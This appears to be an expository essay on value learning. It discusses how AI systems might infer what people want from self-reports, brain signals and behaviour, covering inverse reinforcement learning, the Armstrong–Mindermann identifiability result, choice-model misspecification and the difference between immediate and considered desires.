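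All these figures are based on participants' own reports, including whether they acted on a desire. Someone who wanted a biscuit and didn't eat one may be more likely to report having resisted the desire, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of resistance. The same questionnaire covered the desire, the resistance and the action, so the study can't rule this out.

As a further check, 69 other people rated how problematic each type of desire would be for an average person. Women in the main study reported slightly more conflict than men, but the raters judged the women's desires to be less problematic. Participants with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict than others, although the raters judged their desires to be, if anything, more problematic. These relationships were weak, but they suggest that how much conflict people report depends on how they judge themselves as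 well as on what they want. The raters could also be wrong, because they were judging for an average person and knew nothing about the participants' lives.

The study's design also limited the kinds of desire it could find. Hofmann and colleagues defined desire as an emotionally charged event in which a person's attention centres on something associated with pleasure or relief. Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it is playing some role in a person's mind, and standing when it is not. A parent's wish for her child to do well is a standing desire for most of the day, and the list of 15 types had no obvious place for it. Nearly half the reports were of desires to eat, sleep or drink. The participants' average age was 25, and almost three quarters were students.

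The same desire can be a temptation for one person and a goal for another. UChicago News' *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist* reports that sleep and leisure were the most problematic desires in a related paper by Hofmann, Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs. Hofmann attributed this to tension between the inclination to rest and the demands of work. Those participants were often tempted to sleep, while the viewer is tempted by something that keeps her from sleeping. A system that learned from their answers that people tend to resist the desire for sleep would badly misread her.

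A person can also care about a goal without struggling to keep to it. Participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires, less conflict and less resistance. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) takes this as evidence against the common view that such people are unusually good at resisting temptation, since they differ from others in reporting fewer conflicts. One explanation that Hofmann and colleagues favour is that these people arrange their lives to avoid temptations. Someone who leaves her phone in the kitchen at ten might report no desire for videos and no effort to resist them, yet care more about sleep than someone who stays up watching them.

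### Signals from the brain

Brain recordings might reveal a person's desire without her making a choice or reporting anything, and perhaps when she would rather not admit to it. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) tested whether they could predict people's choices from their brain responses to the options when they were not making decisions. They built statistical models relating these responses to choices, then used the models to predict choices for new items and new groups of people. They found the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

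Economists could use a method like this where they have no choices to observe. But the models use people's choices to learn what a brain response means, so they predict what people would choose. Suppose the viewer swipes out of habit and would be happier asleep. A model that had learned from her swipes could predict the next one perfectly without detecting that she wanted to stop.

Brain scans provide a different kind of support for people's reports of desire. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs*, a review of research on appetites and well-being, describes a study in which Lopez and colleagues scanned people looking at pictures of food. They measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain that seems to help produce the experience of wanting. People with stronger responses also reported stronger desires for food, on average, in experience sampling. In another study, by Demos and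 colleagues, responses in the same structure to pictures of food and sex predicted weight gain and sexual activity six months later. When a scan, a week of reports and later behaviour agree, the flaws of any one method are unlikely to explain the agreement. However, these results concern differences between people, so they do not show whether someone who responds strongly to food in general wants a sandwich now.

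Other researchers have asked whether the brain contains anything like the utilities of economic theory. A person could choose exactly as if she were comparing amounts of value even if no such amounts existed in her head. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* reproduces the summary of a *Nature* paper that makes this point and discusses nerve cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Their activity tracks the subjective value of the goods on offer and of the good chosen, and random variation in this activity correlates with variation in choices. According to the paper's title, these values are causally related to choices. If that is right, it favours the view that preferences are real states over the view that they are summaries of behaviour, at least for simple choices between goods.

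Engineers have begun trying to use such signals. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) decoded subjective values and intended choices from existing recordings of the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys performing a simple economic task. The aim is a brain-machine interface that responds to what its user values and adjusts when the user's valuations change. Forecasting the neural activity allowed the decoder to predict choices sooner, but only when the forecasts also used information about the options the monkey had in each trial.

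Work on people is at an earlier stage. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) used electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to give a language model information about users' preferences. The decoder sorted each signal into one of two preference classes and did clearly better than chance for all ten participants, but its performance was limited when the researchers did not calibrate it to the individual. Calibration presumably means first collecting some of a person's preferences in another way. If so, a system could not rely on this method alone to learn a new user's preferences, although it might need to ask fewer questions after calibration.

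Most bodily signals are also ambiguous. The viewer's pulse may quicken at half past twelve because a clip excites her or because she has just remembered the alarm clock. To tell which, an observer needs to know what was on the screen, what she was thinking about, and probably what she would say if asked.

### When the question shapes the answer

Unlike a person's height, a preference may not always exist before a researcher asks about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by psychologists including Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They also list systematic ways people depart from rational choice. In a framing effect, a person's choice changes with how the options are described. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate or valuation towards it.

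An anchor could affect a measurement of the viewer's desires. A researcher asks whether she would pay more than 2 euros for an undisturbed evening, then asks for the most she would pay. She says 5. If the first question had mentioned 50 euros, she might have said 20. The evening is the same in both cases, and neither answer looks more authentic. A system that received only one answer would treat it as her valuation.

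Different ways of asking can even produce opposite rankings, which psychologists call preference reversal. Suppose someone must choose between a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros and a 10 per cent chance of 90 euros. She chooses the first, but when a researcher asks what each bet is worth to her, she prices the first at 8 euros and the second at 12. If those prices are right, she is indifferent between the first bet and 8 euros, and between the second bet and 12 euros. She prefers 12 euros to 8, so by transitivity she should prefer the second bet, yet she chose the first. Either her preferences are not transitive, or choosing and pricing do not measure the same thing. Both possibilities are a problem for the standard gamble, which needs a single ranking that doesn't depend on how anyone elicits it.

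Self-reports face a similar problem if people explain choices they never made. For example, a woman might mark the left of two photographs as more attractive, and the researcher might then secretly hand her the right one and ask why she chose it. If she doesn't notice the switch and praises the smile in the photograph she was handed, she can't be reporting why she chose it, because she didn't. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Where it occurs, a fluent and sincere explanation doesn't guarantee that the person already had the preference she describes. Her later account is poor evidence of what she preferred when she marked the first photograph, though she may still have had a preference then.

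Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of decisions that suggests where such instability could come from. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as health or helpfulness, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The weighing depends on context and sometimes leaves options unranked. In this model, the viewer could think sleep healthy and videos relaxing both at six in the evening and at half past twelve, but weigh the two differently each time. Her preference between sleep and videos would then be unstable even though her evaluations stayed the same.

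On this account, preferences are not what is stable in a person. The proposal makes value learning harder, because choices and ratings come at the end of the process and a system would have to work back from them to the evaluations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think decisions alone may provide too little information about these evaluations, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing knowledge about evaluative concepts.

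### Stable desires and noisy measures

People don't construct all their desires on the spot, even if they construct some preferences that way. The most common desires in Hofmann and colleagues' study were for food, sleep and drink. The questionnaire may have made people more aware of their hunger, but they would still have been hungry without it. The link between brain responses and behaviour six months later also suggests that some differences in what people want last for months. People seem most likely to construct preferences when they face unfamiliar comparisons, such as putting a price on an undisturbed evening, which they may never have needed to make before.

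The signs of a desire can vary while the desire itself stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants a child named Cecilia to do well. He is readier to act for her when he is wide awake and in a good mood than when he is sleepy or low, and when the benefit is immediate rather than a month away. The thought of a dog biting her makes him feel terrible, while the thought of her catching chickenpox upsets him less, even if he judges the harm to be similar. It is more natural to say that his desire is constant but its influence on his actions and feelings varies than to say that he wants her welfare less whenever he is tired.

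If a desire is simply a disposition to act or to feel pleasure, a change in the disposition is a change in the desire. A theory based on learning, or a holistic one based on many signs together, can instead allow a desire's strength to stay the same while any single sign goes up and down. Measuring such a desire would mean combining many observations of different kinds.

Averaging a person's ratings of a desire reduces the error if the errors are random. Suppose the ratings typically miss the desire's true strength by 1.5 points in either direction, and the errors are independent. The typical error of an average of $n$ ratings is then $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.3 points for 25 ratings. A single rating may be nearly useless even if the desire has a definite strength.

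Anchors and frames are different, because they push answers in one direction. Twenty-five answers that all follow the 50-euro question will agree closely and may all be too high. Varying the question will expose the effect, but researchers can still disagree about what it means. If the viewer reliably says 5 euros after one question and 20 after the other, one researcher can say that she has a stable valuation somewhere in between and that both questions distort it. Another can say that she had no valuation until someone asked. Repeating the questions can't show which researcher is right, because both expect the same answers.

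Another kind of evidence could favour one of the researchers. If the viewer has for months turned down evening work paying about 15 euros, regardless of what anyone had recently asked her, that gives some reason to think an undisturbed evening was worth at least that much to her all along. If her answer instead depends on how her employer words the offer, the second researcher has the better case.

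## Why behaviour alone does not show what someone wants

The third premise of the argument is that enough traces of a person's desires would determine which desires she has. Most value-learning systems use behaviour as the trace, but the premise has a problem when applied to behaviour. Suppose a woman cares about nothing, so every outcome is worth zero to her. No action is then better for her than any other, so whatever she does is optimal. An observer looking for a reward function that makes a person's behaviour optimal can therefore always choose one that is zero everywhere, whoever the person is.

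In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. They also worked out which reward functions belong to the set. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever the person does in each situation. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, her behaviour is optimal if and only if every other action $a$ satisfies

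$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each situation, $P_a$ gives the chances of moving from one situation to another after action $a$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the total reward she can expect from each situation if she keeps acting as she does now. So the condition requires her usual action to lead to prospects at least as good as those from any alternative. If $R$ is zero, both sides are zero and the condition holds.

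Less trivial reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. A woman who cycles to work along a river every morning may like the exercise, hate the bus or enjoy looking at herons. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which her actual choice beats the next best option by the widest margin, while keeping the rewards small and mostly zero. This gives the algorithm a single answer, but we have no particular reason to think that cyclists have the desires that make cycling win by the widest margin.

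More observation helps with this kind of ambiguity. If the council closes the river path and she still cycles, the herons were probably not the reason. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a model in which people choose somewhat randomly but favour better options. They proved that observing such a person in sufficiently different environments allows an observer to recover that person's reward function up to a constant. But the observer has to know the choice model, and nobody knows the true one for humans.

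### Three explanations of a second biscuit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the choice model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is their name for the choice model. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Together the two produce a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

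$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing by watching longer. It must work back from $\pi$ to $p$ and $R$, which is a little like having to name two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

Suppose a plate of biscuits comes round a second time at a meeting, and Martin takes another. At least three explanations fit what he did.

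| Explanation | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and wants the biscuit | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher reward |
| He is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid the biscuit | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lower reward |
| He has no wants and runs on reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes the biscuit whatever the rewards are |

Most people would prefer a more ordinary explanation that also fits Martin's behaviour, for instance that he likes biscuits, is trying to eat fewer of them and gave in.

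Telling Martin that the biscuits contain nuts, to which he is allergic, would not rule out the reflex. He would put his biscuit back, but all three explanations predict this, because each has to cover his whole policy, including what he does when he hears about nuts. The reflex is a complete list of responses, one of which is to put back biscuits that contain nuts. The rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Martin does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the anti-rational one assigns −1 to whatever he does.

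Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Martin's behaviour is therefore compatible with his wanting biscuits or anything else.

A system that acted on the wrong explanation could do Martin a lot of harm. Suppose it can either bring him biscuits or keep them away, and that the outcome he wants is worth 1 to him and the other −1. If the system picks the wrong one, he loses 2 points relative to the best outcome, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that a system can't do better than this in general, because whatever it does, the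 loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, published reviewers' comments with the paper. One reviewer saw little new in these results and thought the important contribution was an argument about simplicity. Scientists regularly face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The theory that Martin is anti-rational looks like one that this preference should rule out.

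Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Martin can get his policy from them with one short extra instruction: apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation of Martin can be much shorter than the shortest description of his policy.
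2. Anyone who has his policy can build each of the three explanations in the table with a few short instructions. For the reflex, the instructions are to output this policy whatever the rewards and to set all rewards to zero.
3. So all three are about as short as any explanation that fits him can be.
4. Any explanation has a mirror image, which reverses all of the person's desires and also reverses how he acts on them. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. Since reversing a sign takes only a short instruction, the mirror image is about as simple as the original.

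They then argue that the ordinary story about Martin is longer than the three odd ones. It has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each one is, which isn't needed to reproduce his behaviour. They cite an experiment on anchoring in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to give the size of the effect in each case and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

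If the ordinary story is longer, a preference for simplicity counts against it. Suppose the reflex explanation adds 100 bits to the description of Martin's policy and the ordinary story adds 5,000. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability. The reflex explanation would then start out $2^{4900}$ times as probable as the ordinary story, and no observation of Martin could change that ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

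Armstrong and Mindermann have proved steps 1 to 4, but only conjecture that the ordinary story is longer. Their evidence for the conjecture is that people disagree about what is rational. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If so, any particular account of Martin's mistakes includes judgements that his behaviour doesn't settle. Another argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer desires from behaviour and haven't found one. That is suggestive, but some things have been found only after centuries of failed searching.

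Step 4 doesn't rely on the conjecture. Even if the ordinary story were the shortest of all, its mirror image, in which Martin dislikes biscuits and wants to eat more of them, would be about as short. A system therefore couldn't use simplicity to choose between the two, although acting on one would mean doing roughly the opposite of acting on the other.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the ordinary story about Martin can be written as a single digit. The proofs cover only languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. It is hard to imagine a sensible language that can't, but nobody has a precise definition of a sensible language.

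One could try measuring simplicity differently, but counting the time a program takes to run doesn't remove the odd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that those three can be mixed. Martin could then be described as acting on reflex in some situations and rationally pursuing whatever he does in the rest.

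*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that data can never change the relative probability of two theories in physics that make all the same predictions, and that in practice this doesn't matter. An engineer can build the same bridge with either. It matters a good deal in Martin's case, because the system is supposed to give him what he wants and the explanations differ on what that is.

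### What evidence from inside could add

There may still be a fact about what Martin wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because "Martin wants a biscuit" is a claim about what is. Their theorems show that facts about behaviour don't settle facts about desires.

Facts about how a person makes decisions might show more about what they want than behaviour alone does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, which are opposite aims in this hand.

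Her call doesn't show which aim she has, but an observer who could see the procedure her brain followed might be able to tell. If she estimated her chances from the cards, thought she would probably win and called, she seems to want the money. If she estimated them from Bob's manner, thought she would probably lose and called anyway, she seems to want Bob to win.

The observer would still have to know what the parts of the procedure mean. Brain activity doesn't come with labels, as a program's variable might be labelled "chance of winning", so a researcher who decides that a certain pattern represents Alice's chance of winning usually relies on her behaviour. The case is encouraging for those who think desires are inner states, but it doesn't yet avoid the problem. An interpretationist takes desires to be part of the best reading of the whole person, so even a complete map of the procedure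 would only be more material to interpret.

### Adding assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding what they call normative assumptions. Observation can't establish these assumptions, which are about what desires people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, a designer could exclude the perfectly anti-rational Martin by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. She could exclude the reflex by assuming that people want at least some things.

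Value learning already depends on assumptions like these. Boltzmann rationality with a positive $\beta$, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann add that such an assumption is unavoidable and that more data won't replace it. If designers state their assumptions openly, other people can at least dispute them.

A system that infers values from behaviour may need substantial input from its designer. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Their method starts with a designer's list of the values that matter in some domain, so it can't discover that someone cares about a value left off the list. It learns how far different outcomes serve each listed value and how much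 weight each person gives to that value. The researchers also assume that the behaviour they study is guided mainly by values. They tested the method on two simulated cases, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

Programmers can also build in assumptions without stating them. Armstrong has pointed out that they use their own sense of what people want when they choose training examples and adjust a system until its output looks right. Suppose a programmer wants a video app to recognise clips that people watch but don't really want to see. She collects five thousand examples and keeps adjusting the program until its classifications match hers. This feels like debugging to her, but the program has learned her judgement of which clips are unwanted, because no recorded fact about the clips determined that.

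She may well be right about most of the clips, if other people would judge them the same way. The risk of error is greater where people disagree, as they might about celebrity gossip, and in unfamiliar situations, where nobody has well-practised instincts.

### Are judgements about other people evidence?

People seem to infer what others want from behaviour alone, which the theorem rules out. If Martin's colleagues saw him take the biscuit, nearly all of them would say he wanted it, and he would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge what others want and often reach similar judgements. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation.

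One can instead treat the shared judgement as evidence that Martin wanted the biscuit, but agreement alone is weak evidence. Five thermometers from a factory that sets them all three degrees too high will also agree. Using the judgements to predict what Martin does next doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the anti-rational explanation gives the same predictions. Martin's remark "I fancied another one" doesn't strengthen it either, because making that remark is part of his policy, and all three explanations in the table cover it.

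A better argument starts with what each colleague knows about herself. When she reaches for a biscuit, she knows that she wants it without having to observe her own behaviour. Martin has the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history, so his desires are probably connected to his actions in a similar way. This similarity is strong evidence against the anti-rational explanation, because it would be very surprising if one member of a species had the reverse connection between desires and actions but still behaved exactly like the others.

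The argument assumes that desires are inner states that cause behaviour. An interpretationist doesn't need the argument, because she already holds that Martin must broadly make sense to count as having desires. She would say that someone who took the anti-rational explanation seriously had not understood the word "want". She therefore treats the colleagues' shared assumption as partly a norm, while someone who thinks desires are inner causes treats it as a well-supported hypothesis. A learning system may use the assumption on either view.

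Neither view supplies much detail, however. Martin's colleagues may agree that he wanted the biscuit and disagree about whether he gave in to temptation or made a sensible exception at the end of a long meeting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The argument from similarity also gets weaker the less someone resembles the person judging them. A colleague who has never tried to eat less, for example, can't draw on her own experience to judge Martin.

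### Learning people's mistakes from data

If nobody knows the choice model, an obvious idea is to learn it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that some researchers add details to the model by hand, for example to allow for temptation or false belief, while others, including Shah and colleagues (2019), try to learn it from data.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such attempt, which was then an anonymous conference submission, as a promising first try. The program starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. This relies on the assumption either that the true planner is close to noisily rational or that the program can practise on examples in which the person's reward function is already known.

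The first is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a system needs. It excludes the anti-rational Martin, who is as far from noisy rationality as possible, but it may also exclude some real people who make large mistakes.

The second assumption moves the problem to the practice examples, where somebody has to know what people want. Suppose a researcher offers a hundred people either 8 euros today or 10 euros next week, and assumes that all of them want as much money as possible. Forty take the 8 euros. The program learns that people give too much weight to the present, and later concludes that Martin's second biscuit was partly a mistake of the same kind. But some of the forty may have needed to buy lunch. If so, 8 euros today was better for them, and the program has recorded a desire as a bias. If the researcher had instead assumed that all hundred chose what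 was best for them, the program would have found no bias in the same data.

Even with perfect practice examples, the program relies on people making the same kinds of mistake about biscuits as about money. Psychologists can at least investigate whether they do.

### Inferring wants from other wants

A different approach looks at how a person's desires fit together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx notes that people have many desires they never act on. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he doesn't want one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. He infers this by assuming the cousin cares about health, which a scorpion would be bad for.

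He uses "value" for any psychological valuation of an outcome, and says that readers may substitute "desire" or "preference". On his account, the value a person gives to an outcome $o$ is whatever it is worth to her in itself, $r(o)$, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

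The first bracket is the value she expects with respect to $x$ if $o$ happens, and the second is the value she expects if it doesn't. The probabilities are her own beliefs, which may be false.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Let us say that catching flu is worth −100 to her and not catching it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 4 per cent if she has the vaccination and 10 per cent if she doesn't. The injection is worth nothing to her in itself. Then

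$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = 0 + \big[(-100)(0.04) + (0)(0.96)\big] - \big[(-100)(0.10) + (0)(0.90)\big] = -4 + 10 = 6$$

If she would also give up 2 points to avoid a sore arm, $r$ is −2 and the vaccination is worth 4. But if she believes she is immune to flu, she expects it to make no difference to her risk, so it is worth −2.

If a system sees Miriam get vaccinated and concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, it might offer her a second dose she doesn't need. A system that knew why she wanted the vaccination could work out that she would also like to avoid a colleague with a cough, even if it had never seen her do so. De Font-Reaulx thinks that most human desires are connected in this way, and that a system could therefore predict what people want even in situations that nobody has yet been in.

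But the method needs some correct desires to start from, and behaviour may not supply them. The 6 points could also come from a Miriam who values flu at only −20 but thinks the vaccination cuts her risk by 30 percentage points, and she would get vaccinated too. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this ambiguity and says that a system can reduce it by using information it already has about a person's beliefs and desires. If the system has already established that Ben hates anchovies, and he picks up a tin of them, it can infer that he probably mistook it for tuna.

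If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam cares about, so that flu is worth 100 to her, the formula gives the vaccination a value of −6. A perfectly anti-rational Miriam with these desires would get vaccinated. Her desires would be as coherent as the ordinary Miriam's, so coherence is no evidence of which set she has. De Font-Reaulx excludes this possibility by assuming that people act sensibly to get what they want. He supports the assumption with neuroscience research which he says shows that the brain calculates expected value. That research is evidence about what happens inside people, which the theorem leaves open.

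### How much harm a wrong choice model does

Most working systems use a simple choice model and hope that it is close enough. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse mathematically how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the person doesn't choose as the model assumes.

The answer depends on how one measures the distance between two reward functions. As with utilities, doubling all the rewards changes the numbers but not what the person prefers. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close, but a system that followed one would choose the behaviour that scores worst on the other. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure that ignores overall scale. It is 0 if the two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in the reverse order.

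If people are Boltzmann-rational and the system models them that way, it is guaranteed to infer the right ranking. But Skalse and Abate's analysis suggests that a very mild error in that model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

Over many meetings, for example, Martin takes a second biscuit 60 per cent of the time. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in utility between taking it and leaving it is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so the system infers that he prefers to take it. But suppose that habit adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds whenever a plate is in front of him. The true difference is then $0.41 - 0.5 = -0.09$, which means he slightly prefers to leave it. On Skalse and Abate's measure, the error is 1, the largest possible. If he took the biscuit 90 per cent of the time, correcting for habit would lower the difference from 2.2 to 1.7,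 and the system would still have the right ranking. A small error in the model is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when a person's preference is weak. A single wrong choice then matters less to the person, but a system that made the same choice for Martin every day could still do him some harm.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds only limited errors when a person is slightly mistaken about her objective, or chooses more or less randomly than the system assumes. If she is twice as consistent as the system assumes, it infers rewards that are twice as large as they should be but in the right order. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the newer one assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains her behaviour. Martin's habit breaks this assumption, because the function that explains his behaviour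 is the reverse of the true one.

Other errors concern what the person knew or could have done. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that the results can be catastrophic when a system is wrong about which options a person had. If the fruit bowl was empty, Martin didn't choose a biscuit over an apple. Similar errors arise when a person fails to notice something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares a method that allows for limited attention with standard inverse reinforcement learning, in a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The standard method assumes that drivers notice everything, so in the comparison it can fit their behaviour by adding a bonus for driving over ice. It could then wrongly infer that a driver who didn't see the ice likes driving over it.

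The way people choose also changes as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model human error assume that it stays fixed. Someone who tries a different biscuit at each of her first five meetings may only be finding out which she likes, but a system that makes this assumption could conclude that she values variety.

### Predicting choices without knowing desires

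If simple choice models are wrong, one could replace them with a model trained on a vast number of real choices. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They took an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on the results of psychological experiments. According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the leading models designed for each task.

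Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. They treat its success as a sign that it has something in common with the way people think, and also report that its internal representations became more like human data during training. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring mechanism from behaviour, arguing that a system can reproduce what people do by quite different means.

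For value learning, the difficulty would remain even if Binz and colleagues were right about the mechanism. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Centaur is an estimate of the policy $\pi$. They assumed an observer that knew $\pi$ perfectly, and even that observer couldn't tell which explanation of Martin was true. A flawless Centaur would predict that he takes the second biscuit and what he says about it afterwards, but it would contain no separate record of what he wants. Those predictions would be enough for a café deciding how many biscuits to order, but a system that is supposed to help Martin has to know whether to offer him the plate.

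A good predictor might still make it easier to study desires. On Michael Smith's theory, for example, the best evidence of a desire is how behaviour changes when beliefs change. A researcher could use the model to predict what Martin would do if he thought the biscuits were stale or meant for somebody else, and could try a thousand such variations in an afternoon. She would need to check that the predictions hold for cases unlike the experiments in the training data. She would also have to assume that Martin acts to get what he wants, because an anti-rational Martin would respond to every variation just as a rational one would.

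## Immediate desire and considered preference

A system with a complete and correct list of the late-night viewer's desires would still have to work out what she values. The argument's fourth premise allows that only some of her desires may settle this, so the system needs a way to tell which ones. A common answer distinguishes immediate desires from considered preferences. An immediate desire is a felt pull toward something now, often caused by an emotion, an appetite or a cue such as the opening frame of the next clip. A considered preference is one that a person holds after reflection and endorses. If only considered preferences count, the viewer values sleep and her swiping is a lapse.

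This answer treats at least four distinctions as one. A desire may appeal to a person or only lead her to act. It may be about something in the world or about her other desires. It may agree or disagree with her judgement of what is worth having, and it may or may not give extra weight to the present. In the viewer's case, the desire for videos seems to fall on one side of all four distinctions and the desire for sleep on the other, which makes the distinctions easy to confuse.

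### What appeals to a person and what she chooses

The philosopher Justin Gosling described a man who has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression, and the man reluctantly visits him instead. Afterwards he says he didn't want to go at all. But nobody forced him, so a listener could reply that he must have wanted the visit more than the walk.

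Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that both are right because "want" has two senses, which Wayne Davis calls appetitive and volitive desire. A person has an appetitive desire for what she finds appealing and views with pleasure. She has a volitive desire for whatever she intends to do, and reasons and value judgements can give her one even if the prospect doesn't appeal to her. Gosling's man had an appetitive desire for the walk and a volitive desire for the visit. Heathwood's appetitive desires extend beyond food and drink to include the attraction of getting a job offer or seeing one's candidate win an election.

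A desire can be very strong in the choice-based sense but involve almost no attraction. In an example from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when someone remarks how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees but feels little. Yet she would pay more to avoid that fate than to satisfy nearly any other desire she has that day. Heathwood notes that attraction is harder to measure than choice-based desire, because people often choose things that don't attract them.

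The viewer has both kinds of desire for the next clip, because it appeals to her and she also plays it intentionally. She had a volitive desire for sleep when she set the reminder, though sleep may never have appealed to her much. If she has stopped enjoying the clips, her desire for them is now purely volitive. Volitive desires therefore can't be the subset that shows what she values.

A man who hands his wallet to a robber does so intentionally and for an excellent reason, but he doesn't value the robber's having his money. The same man may find football with his daughter very appealing and value it more than anything else he does.

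Heathwood thinks that only appetitive desires count towards a person's well-being. He describes a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. The man always does what he most wants, in the volitive sense, but the month is miserable. Heathwood's claim is about what benefits people, and the smoker may value quitting however bad he feels. But a system that treated his cravings as noise would miss how unpleasant the month was for him.

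### Wanting and liking

Appetitive desire, in Davis's sense, may combine two states. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", which is close to appetite or craving, from "liking", which is close to how good something tastes. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, notes that the two involve distinct brain processes and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

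Much of the evidence comes from rats. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats still enjoy tastes after losing the brain's reward system. Drugs and electrodes that stimulate this system can cause pleasure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some drugs seem to cause pleasure without it.

Another experiment, by Tindell and colleagues in 2009, used very salty tastes, which rats normally neither like nor want. When the rats were short of salt, they came to like and want these tastes. They wanted the salt before they had tasted it while short of it, so they can't have been relying on a memory of enjoying it. A record of the rats' choices when they had enough salt would have been a poor guide to what they wanted when they were short of it.

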